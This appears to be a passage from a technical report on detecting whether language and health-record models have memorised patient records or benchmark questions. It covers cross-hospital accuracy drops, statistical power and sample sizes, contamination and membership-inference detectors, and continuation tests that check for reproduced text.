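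Memory also has little room to help when a model already scores close to the maximum, as on the Tongji dataset. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of a random 10% of patients. Remembering an outcome helps only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, so:

gain in accuracy = share of patients remembered × error rate without memory

For a model that would be 60% accurate without memory, memory adds 0.10 × 0.40, or four points. For one that would be 97% accurate, it adds only 0.3 points. Leakage can hide memorisation in the same way, by raising the score on both datasets until few errors remain. A harder task makes memorisation easier to detect because it leaves more errors for memory to correct. A tester can also look separately at the patients whom clean reference models get wrong, because memory would help most in those cases.

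Memorisation can also go unnoticed if the model has seen the outside records too, so private or very recent records are safest to test with. But even a model that has seen none of the test records may have trained on something very similar.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They call these items semantic duplicates and training on them soft contamination. In the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, they found semantic duplicates of every problem in the programming test MBPP and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

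They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and scored it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact copies or new versions of the questions. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the duplicated half and 2 on the other, while new versions raised it by 9 and 7. New versions of questions from ZebraLogic, a logic test, did not help. Training on items that were only similar to MuSR or MBPP questions brought no substantial gain.

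Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of duplication. For half of the MuSR questions, they added four new versions of each to a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three language models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates had got worse.

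The same thing could happen with hospital data, although patient records differ from programming and logic questions. Clinical notes often repeat earlier notes, and researchers have turned MIMIC text into questions and summaries. A model trained on such material might improve on all MIMIC patients, including those whose records it never saw. Comparing training patients with held-out patients would then miss most of the gain, just as comparing the two halves of MuSR would.

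A test at another hospital might detect the gain, depending on how far the gain spreads. The improvement on MuSR did not extend to a related test, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test. A gain confined to MIMIC would produce an excess drop, which the tester might wrongly attribute to memory of individual patients. On MBPP, however, the new versions also raised accuracy on a second programming test from 55% to 67%. If a gain from MIMIC text spread to other hospitals' records in the same way, the excess drop would shrink or disappear.

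### Separating distribution shift from memory

One way to deal with case mix is to weight patients so that the two groups match. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose such a method in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, to separate the effect of the patients' characteristics from a model's failure to generalise.

In an invented example, 80% of patients at the home hospital and 50% at the outside hospital have planned admissions, and the rest are emergencies. The model is 87% accurate at home. At the outside hospital, it is 90% accurate for planned admissions and 70% for emergencies, or 80% overall. If the outside hospital had the home hospital's mix of patients, the model's accuracy there would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%, so case mix explains six of the seven points lost.

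When there are many characteristics to balance, the tester can calculate the weights from a classifier that estimates how likely each patient is to come from the home dataset. This works only if the two groups overlap. If the outside hospital has no transplant patients, weighting cannot make up for their absence, and if it has only three, their results will count for far too much. Weighting also cannot correct for differences that the records do not show, or for a code that means different things in the two hospitals.

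If the classifier can read the full notes, it may separate the datasets perfectly by their placeholders, which would not show whether the cases differ in difficulty. Even a real difference between patients does not necessarily lower a model's score. Debray and colleagues found that the model for leg clots performed adequately in all three outside groups, including the two that the classifier could distinguish fairly well.

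A model trained at the outside hospital shows how well the same information can predict the outcome there. If it scores no better than the tested model, the outside task is probably difficult. If it scores much better, as the local EEG model did, the tested model lacks something it could have learned from the local records. The local model must be tested on patients who were not in its training data. Its score shows only how well one method can do, and a better method might show that the task is easier than it seems.

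A very small model is another useful comparison because it can store little about individual patients. *A Prediction Model for Risk of Death in Kidney Transplant Recipients* tested models with only 7 to 13 parameters. Their AUROCs were 0.78 to 0.80 on the original patients. On outside groups, their AUROCs for predictions one year after the transplant were 0.66 to 0.79. The lowest figure is uncertain (interval 0.54 to 0.77), but drops of several points were common.

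Running the test in both directions can show whether one hospital's patients are simply harder. It requires two models of the same design, one trained at each hospital, and a test of both models at both hospitals. The figures here are invented:

| | Tested at hospital A | Tested at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at hospital A | 84% | 78% |
| Trained at hospital B | 82% | 80% |

The model from hospital A loses six points when tested at hospital B, while the model from hospital B gains two when tested at hospital A. Both models score lower at hospital B, so its patients are harder. But each model also beats the other by two points at its own hospital. This home advantage is the average of the two drops, (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 points. The other four points of the first model's drop come from the harder patients.

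A model's advantage at its home hospitals can still come from either local habits or memory. If neither model trained on the test patients or their other records, memory of those patients cannot explain the advantage. If the test includes training patients, the tester should also score held-out patients from the same hospitals. Outsiders can do none of this with a closed language model because they cannot retrain it. They can still match the inputs, reweight the patients and use several clean reference models, but they cannot fully separate what the model learned about a hospital from its memory of the patients.

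## How many records does it take to detect memorisation?

A tester typically needs 5,000 to 10,000 records from each health system to detect an excess drop of two percentage points in accuracy. The number rises steeply if the model has seen only a small share of the home records. Adding records from the same two hospitals stops helping beyond a certain point.

### False alarms and missed effects

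The tester starts by assuming that the true excess drop is zero and that any other value in the data is due to chance. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. They choose a threshold in advance and reject the null hypothesis if the measured excess drop exceeds it.

The false-positive rate is the chance that a result exceeds the threshold when the null hypothesis is true, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance that a result exceeds the threshold when an effect of a given size is real. The usual target is 80%, so the test misses one in five real effects of that size. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers power, so the only way to improve both is to reduce the noise, usually by adding records.

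The noise in a score is its standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar records. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a tester's standard error is half its proper size, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate will actually have a rate of about 21%.

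The same paper describes checking the whole procedure by running it on two samples of answers from one model. The true difference is zero, so the test should not detect one. This checks the statistics, but not whether the new hospital would be equally hard for two different models.

### How unseen records dilute the signal

Suppose a model saw 10% of the home records in training, and this raised its accuracy on those records by 20 points. It gains nothing on the other 90%, so its score on the whole home dataset rises by only 0.10 × 20 = 2 points.

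Memorisation will usually be harder to detect than in this example. Memory helps only where a model would otherwise be wrong, so a model that is 80% accurate without it gains the full 20 points on the seen records only if it has memorised every outcome in them. If it has memorised a quarter of the outcomes, it gains 5 points on the seen records and half a point on the whole dataset.

### The sample size for a two-point excess drop

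Each prediction is either right or wrong, so when a model is 80% accurate, the variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the variance of its score on *n* records is 0.16/*n*. The excess drop combines four scores, because each of two models is tested on two datasets. If the four scores are independent, their variances add up to 0.64/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.8/√*n*.

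Memorisation of home records should make the excess drop positive, so the tester can use a one-sided test. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, the true effect must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. An effect of 2 points must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives:

*n* = 2.487² × 0.64 / 0.02² ≈ 9,900 records per health system

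A two-sided test, which would also look for a negative excess drop, needs about 27% more.

The tester needs only half as many records if they compare the two models record by record. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions, because models tend to do badly on the same ones. Suppose both models are 80% accurate and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Both are right on 72% of the records and both are wrong on 12%. Only one is right on the remaining 16%, compared with 32% if their results were uncorrelated.

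Only records on which the models disagree add noise to the difference between them. The variance of that difference is therefore 0.16/*n* in each dataset and 0.32/*n* for the excess drop, which halves the number of records needed to about 4,900 per system. A tester can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot before deciding how many records to collect.

The table extends the calculation to other shares of seen records, still assuming a gain of 20 points on each.

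| Home records seen | Rise in home score | Records per system, independent results | Records per system, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10% | 2 points | 9,900 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 1 point | 39,600 | 19,800 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 989,000 | 495,000 |

Halving the share of seen records quadruples the number needed. When 1% of records have been seen, even the paired test needs more records than the 431,231 hospital stays in the 2008–2019 release of MIMIC-IV. Real comparisons are much smaller. The study that compared MIMIC with private Chinese records used 2,500 cases from each. At that size, with accuracy near 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the test would have about a 55% chance of detecting a 2-point excess drop.

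If one dataset is much larger than the other, the size of the smaller one limits how small an excess drop the test can detect. Even with unlimited home records, the paired test needs about 2,500 outside records to detect an excess drop of 2 points.

Many clinical studies report AUROC instead of accuracy, and the precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on the number of cases with the rarer outcome. Of 10,000 typical MIMIC-IV stays, about 210 end in death. An AUROC of 0.85 on those stays has a standard error of about 1.7 points by a standard approximation, compared with 0.4 points for an accuracy of 80% on the same number of stays. A tester who uses AUROC therefore needs to consider the number of deaths as well as the number of stays.

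Language models add another source of noise because they can give different answers to the same question. Averaging several answers per record reduces this noise. In an example from Miller with questions of widely varying difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers could never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and increase the total noise.

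### Repeat visits and the number of hospitals

The calculation so far assumes that records are independent, but visits by the same patient are not, and MIMIC-IV has about 2.4 stays per patient. A model that predicts correctly for a patient's first visit will often do so for the second too, and a model that has memorised the patient may get every visit right.

Suppose every patient has three visits, and the results on any two visits by the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then twice as large as for independent visits (1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2). The paired test would need about 9,800 visits from about 3,300 patients, instead of 4,900 visits.

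Miller found even larger effects in language model benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error about a third of the correct one, so the test provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent questions. For hospital records, the tester can use one visit per patient or calculate standard errors that treat each patient as a cluster.

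Testing too few hospitals creates a similar problem. Thousands of records can show precisely how two models differ at one home hospital and one outside hospital, but they still compare only two hospitals. Suppose the tested model's lead over the reference model varies between hospitals for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of three points. A lead two points above average at the home hospital would then be unremarkable, however many records were tested. That much variation is plausible, since two versions of the model that moved from Boston to Chicago showed excess drops of 2.8 to 9.3 points without having seen the test patients.

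Testing more outside hospitals would show how much the lead normally varies. If the home hospital were one of 20 similar hospitals, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest lead, so a tester needs at least 19 outside hospitals before ranking first is significant at the 5% level. eICU has 208 hospitals, but they average roughly 1,000 admissions each, so the lead at a typical one would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if the home hospital clearly ranked first, the cause could be local habits rather than memorisation.

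### The smallest share of seen records a test can detect

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ask more generally how large a share of a benchmark's items a model must have seen before any test of its behaviour can detect the contamination. The test can use accuracy or a more sensitive measure, such as the probability the model assigns to each item's text.

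Their starting point is that a partly seen benchmark is a mixture. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of results on unseen items, *P*₁ the distribution on seen items, and *α* the exposed fraction, the share of items the model has seen. The results on the whole benchmark then follow

*Q* = (1 − *α*)*P*₀ + *αP*₁

How easily a test can detect the seen items depends on how different the two distributions are. Shihab and colleagues measure this by the separability, *ρ*. It is zero if the model behaves in the same way on seen and unseen items, and large if seen items often produce results that are rare among unseen ones. (Formally, *ρ*² is the chi-square divergence of *P*₁ from *P*₀, which is the average of (*P*₁/*P*₀ − 1)² over unseen items.)

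With *m* independent items, the limit on detection depends on the product

*α* × *ρ* × √*m*

When this product is close to zero, no test can have power much above its false-positive rate. Suppose a model has seen 5% of 1,000 items and the separability is 0.5. The product is then 0.05 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 0.8, and the bound implies that no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have more than about 52% power. Because the product grows with the square root of the number of items, halving the exposed fraction quadruples the number of items needed.

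Testers cannot usually measure separability directly, because a model's behaviour has too many aspects. They can measure how well one particular score works. Shihab and colleagues define a score's efficacy, *e*, as the difference between its average on seen and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation on unseen items. Efficacy cannot exceed separability. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the smallest exposed fraction that the score can detect is approximately

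*α* = 2.49 / (*e* × √*m*)

For a score with an efficacy of 0.5 and 1,000 items, this is 2.49 / (0.5 × 31.6), or about 16%. If the model had seen only 5% of the items, the test would have about 20% power, so it would miss the exposure four times out of five.

The same formula applies to the earlier accuracy example. A gain of 20 points divided by the standard deviation of a single result (√0.16 = 0.4) gives an efficacy of 0.5. Detecting an exposed fraction of 10% then requires about 2,470 records, a quarter of the 9,900 calculated above. Fewer are needed because the formula assumes that the tester already knows how a clean model would score on the home records. To calculate the excess drop, the tester has to estimate that score from three others.

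Estimating the clean level from a limited number of unseen items also reduces statistical power. With 1,000 suspect items and 1,000 clean ones, the effective number of items is 500, and the smallest detectable fraction rises from 16% to 22%. With 250 clean items, it rises to 35%. The effective number can never exceed the number of clean items, so a large home dataset can't make up for a small comparison set.

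The wording of the training text matters too. Shihab and colleagues further trained a small language model on 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, with four copies of each. Exact copies raised efficacy by 1.01, paraphrases by 0.70, and versions with the words shuffled by 0.44, relative to a model given the same extra training without the questions. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. Because the required sample falls with the square of efficacy, detecting paraphrases would take about twice as many items as detecting exact copies. The comparison is rough because the paraphrases covered only 138 of the questions. If the pattern holds for clinical text, questions written from MIMIC notes would be harder to detect than the notes themselves.

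### Where the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues tested their sample-size formula on small language models. They split collections of text such as Wikipedia articles at random, trained each model further on one half, and then mixed seen and unseen passages in known proportions. In all nine cases that passed their validity checks, the formula's sample size was too small. It should have given 80% power but gave between 1% and 74%, and it was typically about 59% of the size needed.

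The measured efficacy stayed fairly stable between the planning data and the test data, so it was not the main problem. The formula assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which can be a poor approximation when there are few items. In an earlier set of three tests, the formula gave sample sizes of only 30, 8 and 14 passages. Shihab and colleagues suspect that this approximation and a cautious test together caused the failure, but they did not separate their effects.

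Simulation worked better than the formula. It repeatedly drew samples from the planning data, ran the actual test on each, and increased the sample size until the test detected the exposure often enough. The resulting sample sizes gave 79% to 92% power in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target power, so it produced no sample size, while the formula produced a sample size of 22 items, which gave 1% power.

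The formula gave such a small number of passages because the models in these experiments had strongly memorised the text, with efficacies of about 2 to 5 in the earlier tests. A hospital test will probably have a weaker signal and use thousands of records, so the normal approximation should be more reliable. Simulation is still worthwhile, especially if the score takes extreme values for a few patients.

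### Why a negative result needs its power

A test can find no evidence of contamination either because the model is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab and colleagues argue that readers can interpret a negative result only if they also know the score's efficacy, the number of items and the results of the validity checks. In the example with 1,000 items, the tester could report 80% power to detect an exposed fraction of 16% or more, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that the model had not seen 5% of the patients.

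In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) give a good example of reporting a negative result together with the test's statistical power. Their method compares a benchmark's published order with shuffled orders, as in the test on OmniMedVQA, so it does not need a set of unseen questions. They first trained a language model on data that included each test set a known number of times. The method easily detected all the sets that appeared ten or more times, but could not reliably detect sets of about 1,000 questions that appeared once.

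The researchers then found little evidence of contamination in several public models. They concluded that most of the test sets were unlikely to have appeared more than two to ten times in the models' training text, but not that they had never appeared. This matters for hospital records because a leaked file might appear only once.

If the measured excess drop is close to zero, the tester should also report an upper limit for the true value. With 4,900 records per system and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a measured excess drop of exactly zero gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.3 points. The tester could then claim that any effect is smaller than 2 points, but not that it is smaller than 1. Before looking at the results, the tester should decide how small an effect must be to be unimportant.

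Estimating how much of a benchmark a model has seen is harder still. Shihab and colleagues derived a lower limit for this fraction that requires very few assumptions, but it never rose above zero in their tests with 512 items. If a model had seen 10 to 20% of the items, showing that it had seen any of them with this method would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each comparison group.

### How detectors perform in practice

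Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 language models and known training data. Of 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct.

The most successful of the three, dataset inference, combines weak evidence from many items. It needs a suspect set and a comparison set of similar items that the model has definitely not seen. The tester calculates several signs of familiarity for each item, such as how well the model predicts its words. The tester then fits a simple statistical model on one part of the data to find which signs distinguish the suspect items from the comparison items, and uses the rest to check whether the suspect items still look more familiar on average. Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 items from each set to fit the statistical model and, where they had enough, at least 1,000 for the check. They counted a p-value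 below 0.1 as a detection.

In post-hoc dataset inference, the tester creates a comparison set by training a small language model on part of the suspect data and using it to generate new endings for the remaining passages. The tester then checks whether the audited model's familiarity with the endings helps distinguish real ones from generated ones better than the text alone would allow.

The third detector, CoDeC, places another item from the same dataset before each suspect item. The extra example usually raises the model's confidence if it wasn't trained on the dataset, because the example shows the format and vocabulary. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example tends to raise confidence less, or even lower it. CoDeC reports the share of items on which confidence falls and treats a share above 80% as strong evidence of contamination.

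The table shows the number of correct results in three of the experiments. The last row shows the baseline without a detector, where every answer is "not trained on this data".

| Method | Pythia models, parts of their training corpus | OLMo 2 models, public benchmarks | Medical models, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not tested |
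| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 |
| Always "not trained" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 28 |

Dataset inference worked well on the Pythia models, whose developers had set aside text from the same sources as the training data. On OLMo 2, however, it produced six false positives. It indicated that all three sizes of the model had trained on the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, although none had. Zarzecki and colleagues had used each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set. They suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that this difference caused the false positives.

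Most failures of post-hoc dataset inference were caused by a lack of data. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the artificial endings were so poor that a classifier could often recognise them without using the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on far more text, the number of correct results on the Pythia models rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. CoDeC had a different problem. It flagged all the Pythia datasets, including those the models had not been trained on. It could recognise a familiar kind of text but not identify which part of it had been used in training.

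Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven models, including versions of MedGemma and Meditron3, on two sets of medical exam questions. Each model had trained on the training questions from both sets. Dataset inference never wrongly flagged the test questions as training data, but it detected only 4 of the 14 cases in which a model had trained on the data. It missed all seven cases for MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions in the style of US licensing exams. CoDeC did worse than simply labelling every case "not trained", partly because inconclusive results counted as wrong.

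These models had trained directly on the questions, so a negative result from such a detector is weak evidence that a general model has never seen a hospital's notes. Exam questions are also shorter and more uniform than patient records, so the detection rates may not apply to records.

### The missing comparison set

False positives are a bigger problem with hospital records. If the training and test questions of a single benchmark can differ enough to cause a false positive, records from two hospitals almost certainly can. A detector that compares notes from Boston and San Francisco could wrongly flag a model as trained on the Boston notes just because their style is easier to predict.

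Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires that someone who reads only the text of an item, without access to the model, be unable to guess better than chance whether it belongs to the suspect set or the comparison set. Items from a different source or a later period fail this test. This rules out the two obvious comparison sets for MIMIC, which are another hospital's records and records of later patients from the same hospital.

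A random split made before training is the most reliable solution, and developers of EHR foundation models can easily make one. For a closed language model that may have seen MIMIC, the closest substitute is the MIMIC team's internal test set, which outsiders can't use.

A tester can at least check a proposed comparison set by training a classifier, like the one for case mix, on the text alone. Shihab and colleagues did this for six tests in which the seen and unseen passages came from different collections. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.95, so they did not treat the results of those tests as evidence of memorisation. When they split a single collection at random, the AUROC was close to 0.5.

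*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) raises the related objection that a tester would have to run a detector on many similar models not trained on the data to know how often it wrongly flags a model. For a large commercial model, this would mean repeating an enormously expensive training process. The paper makes exceptions for randomly chosen canaries (sequences planted in the data before training), watermarked data, and cases where a model reproduces the data.

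The excess drop avoids the need for a matched set, but it relies on the reference model's drop, which is only an estimate. Uncertainty in this kind of estimate can change whether a result is significant. Braun compared a model's internal activity on suspect and comparison items, then subtracted an estimate of the difference due to the text. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for the uncertainty in that estimate, so it was no longer significant at the 5% level.

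Treating the reference model's drop as exact would be the same mistake. If the four scores were independent and equally precise, this would omit half of the variance and raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 12%.

### Tests that flag individual records

Some tests examine records one at a time and flag those the model appears to have trained on. They can detect a much smaller exposed fraction than a comparison of average scores can, provided they almost never flag an unseen record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends judging these tests by the share of training records they find at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, rather than by average accuracy, which does not show whether a test can identify any record with confidence.

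*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test can detect, using the example of one that wrongly flags one unseen record in 1,000 and is run on 1,000 training records. Even if the model reveals nothing about those records, the test will flag one on average, with an 8.0% chance of three or more flags and a 1.9% chance of four or more. The tester therefore needs at least four flags to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

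The detection limit is the smallest share of records the model could reveal that would still produce at least four flags 95% of the time. If the test flags every record the model reveals, the limit is 0.67%, or about seven records in 1,000. The limit rises to 1.35% if the test flags half of them, and to 6.8% if it flags a tenth.

| Records tested | False-positive rate | Flags needed | Detection limit at full sensitivity |
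|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16 | 1.31% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 118 | 0.036% |

A larger test can detect memorisation of a smaller share of records, but that share represents more people. At 100,000 records, the detection limit is 0.036%, or about 36 patients.

The first test also shows that the formula from Shihab and colleagues can fail when there are few flags. With 1,000 records, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same 95% power, the formula would give a detection limit of about 0.33%, half the correct figure, because the number of flags is too small to follow a normal distribution.

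These limits assume that the tester knows the false-positive rate. If the tester estimates it from 1,000 unseen records and one of them is flagged, the tester needs seven flags among the training records, and the detection limit rises from 0.67% to 1.2%. For hospital data, estimating the rate again requires unseen records that resemble the training records.

Many of these tests compare the audited model with a reference model, so their sensitivity also depends on the reference model's training data. Brännvall and colleagues cite one test that found 18.9% of a language model's training records, at a false-positive rate of 1%, when the reference model was trained on text from the same source as those records. With similar text from another source, it found 4.9%. By the same calculation, a test of 1,000 records would have a detection limit of about 7% in the first case and 33% in the second.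 A tester who has to train the reference model on another hospital's notes could lose a similar amount of sensitivity.

Membership inference tests also frequently flag unseen records that are very similar to training records, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. A test could have a low false-positive rate across all patients and still often be wrong about, say, older patients with routine pneumonia. The tester should therefore measure the false-positive rate within groups of similar patients.

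An average can also hide the patients most at risk. In a case that Brännvall and colleagues cite, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% identified 4% of records overall but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. They recommend reporting results for the most vulnerable records separately.

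## Can a finished model be made to reveal the records it has seen?

A tester can give a trained model part of a record and check whether it produces the rest. This does not require retraining the model and often needs only its ordinary written output, so outsiders can test commercial models too. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage was almost certainly trained on that text. Shorter matches are harder to interpret, because hospital text is repetitive and a capable model can often predict what comes next.

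### Continuing half a report

Suppose a tester gives a model the first half of a patient's chest X-ray report, and the model continues with a sentence ruling out a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. The real report contains the same sentence, but this proves very little, because radiologists write it about thousands of patients. The tester therefore also compares the continuation with a random report from the same hospital. Stock phrases should appear in both reports, so the continuation suggests memorisation only if it matches the patient's report more closely than the random one.

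In July 2026, Li and colleagues used 200 MIMIC radiology reports to check their diagnosis benchmark, EarlyDx, for contamination. They cut each report halfway through the findings, asked three language models to continue it, and searched the continuations for word sequences that exactly matched the withheld text.

| Model | Average longest match, true text | Average longest match, random report | Exact ten-word matches, true text | Exact ten-word matches, random report |
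|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0% |
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues describe the percentages as fractions of ten-word sequences. The percentages are more likely to be shares of reports, since the longest match in a typical report was only three or four words. Neither 6.3% nor 3.2% of 200 is a whole number, so the team probably tested the two commercial models on fewer reports. One match in 16 reports and one in 31 would give these figures.

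The team does not treat the matches as proof of memorisation, because the longest was only twelve words, which a standard reporting phrase could produce, and the samples for the commercial models were small. Nor does the team rule out that these two models had seen the records, because their output matched the true text but never the random reports. The team also points out that exposure to the records could affect a model's behaviour without making it repeat their wording.

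The random report is a rather weak control because it may describe a different kind of scan. A head CT report, for example, will share few phrases with the continuation of a chest X-ray report. Even Nemotron's longest matches were 1.3 words longer with the true text than with the random report. A stricter control would be another patient's report on the same kind of scan, with a similar opening.

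The EarlyDx team also argues that memorisation does not explain the benchmark's results, since the models rarely produced diagnoses that were missing from the input. This is evidence against widespread recall of diagnoses, but a model could still have memorised a few patients' records.

### Completing half a question

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes an earlier continuation test called MELD, the memorization effects Levenshtein detector. The model receives the first half of an exam question and generates the second. The tester then finds the Levenshtein distance between the generated and the original text, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other:

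similarity = 1 − Levenshtein distance / largest possible distance

Turning "hypotension" into "hypertension" takes two single-letter changes. The largest possible distance is 12, the length of the longer word, so the similarity is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. Words with opposite meanings can therefore score fairly high. MELD counts an answer as a near-exact match only if its similarity is at least 0.95, and its result is the share of questions that meet this threshold.

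In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used MELD to screen questions from eight medical datasets. OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored much higher, and some models reproduced questions from two widely used exam collections with over 95% of the characters correct. The team checked high scores on two other datasets by hand and attributed some of them to standard medical terminology. It concluded that a match strongly indicates memorisation, but that nobody knows how many memorised questions MELD misses.

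A variant in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) is less informative because it compares each model's answer with a question that was given in full in the prompt. It therefore measures copying from the prompt, not recall of withheld text. None of the answers from seven models reached the 50% similarity that would have raised suspicion.

MELD suits short questions better than long clinical notes. A model could reproduce several sentences of a discharge summary exactly and still fall far short of 95% similarity over the whole second half.

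### Models trained openly on medical text

Li, Qian and colleagues tested whether medical language models reproduce exact passages from their training data. They gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training document and had it generate 500 more. They counted the document as memorised if the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original text. For comparison, they ran the same test on the general model from which each medical model had been built.

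With 50-token prompts from clinical guidelines, the rate was 1.23% for Llama 2, 10.48% for Meditron-7B (a version of Llama 2 with further training on medical text) and 21.78% for the larger Meditron-70B. Much of what Meditron-7B had memorised was of little use. Of the 400 matching guideline passages the team read, 192 were stock disclaimers.

Later training did not erase most of this material. The team trained Meditron-7B further on exam questions and compared the two versions. Of the 50-token guideline passages that either version reproduced, both reproduced 72% when the prompts were short and 87% when they were 500 tokens long. A general model that learned hospital notes early in training could therefore still reproduce them after further training on other tasks.

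In the same study, the team also trained two language models to list each patient's diagnoses, using the records of 10,000 patients from the Yale New Haven Health System without de-identifying them. The share of new patients whose diagnosis Llama 3 ranked first rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. The table shows how often the models reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of a training record.

| Model | 50-token prompt | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
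|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.69% | 4.17% | 7.24% |
| Llama 3, after training | 2.29% | 3.89% | 17.26% | 23.82% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3, before training | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1.03% | 5.18% | 8.82% |
| Med-Llama-3, after training | 4.63% | 7.53% | 22.27% | 25.88% | 30.52% |

Before training, the two models matched 7% to 9% of the private records when given 500-token prompts, though neither had probably seen them. They may have predicted stock phrases, or repeated parts of the prompt that also occurred later in the record. An auditor could therefore find a similar rate on MIMIC notes in a closed model that had never seen them.

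The rise after training came partly from the models learning how Yale's doctors write, and not only from memory of individual patients. Testing the models on Yale patients left out of training would show how much of the rise came from learning that writing style. Me-LLaMA's 15.32% on MIMIC-III notes does not separate the two effects either, because the comparison was with a general model and not with unseen notes from the same hospital.

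The trained Llama 3 also reproduced 3,192 identifiers that the team confirmed in the patients' records. These were 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the ages and dates may have been in the prompt or easy to guess. Even a name may not come from memory of that patient, because the same doctor may sign many reports. The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use.

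Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked did not prevent memorisation. Memorisation in Med-Llama-3 had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, and the model diagnosed new patients most accurately after the seventh. Three more passes raised the memorisation rate from 7.53% to 11.61% and made the diagnoses less accurate.

### Six tests on a model trained on MIMIC-IV

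Models trained on medical codes need different tests, because they generate events, such as laboratory results and diagnoses, instead of sentences. Tonekaboni and colleagues devised six such tests and applied them to EHRMamba2, a foundation model for electronic health records trained on MIMIC-IV.

The trajectory test measures how closely the model can reconstruct a patient's record. The team had the model generate 100 codes from no prompt, from the patient's age, or from the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, and compared them with the codes that came next in the record. The distance measure treats two similar antibiotics as closer than an antibiotic and a painkiller, and penalises events at the wrong time. Longer prompts gave closer reconstructions, but the closest were of short records full of routine, mostly normal laboratory results. Such records are easy to predict and reveal little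 about the patient.

The sensitivity test looks for diagnoses that could harm a patient if disclosed. The team removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations for each patient, and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

| Prompt | Infectious disease, AUROC (patients flagged) | Substance abuse, AUROC (patients flagged) | Mental health, AUROC (patients flagged) |
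|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 (0) | 0.622 (0) | 0.604 (0) |
| 10 codes | 0.672 (6) | 0.706 (49) | 0.669 (8) |
| 20 codes | 0.697 (8) | 0.719 (41) | 0.681 (11) |
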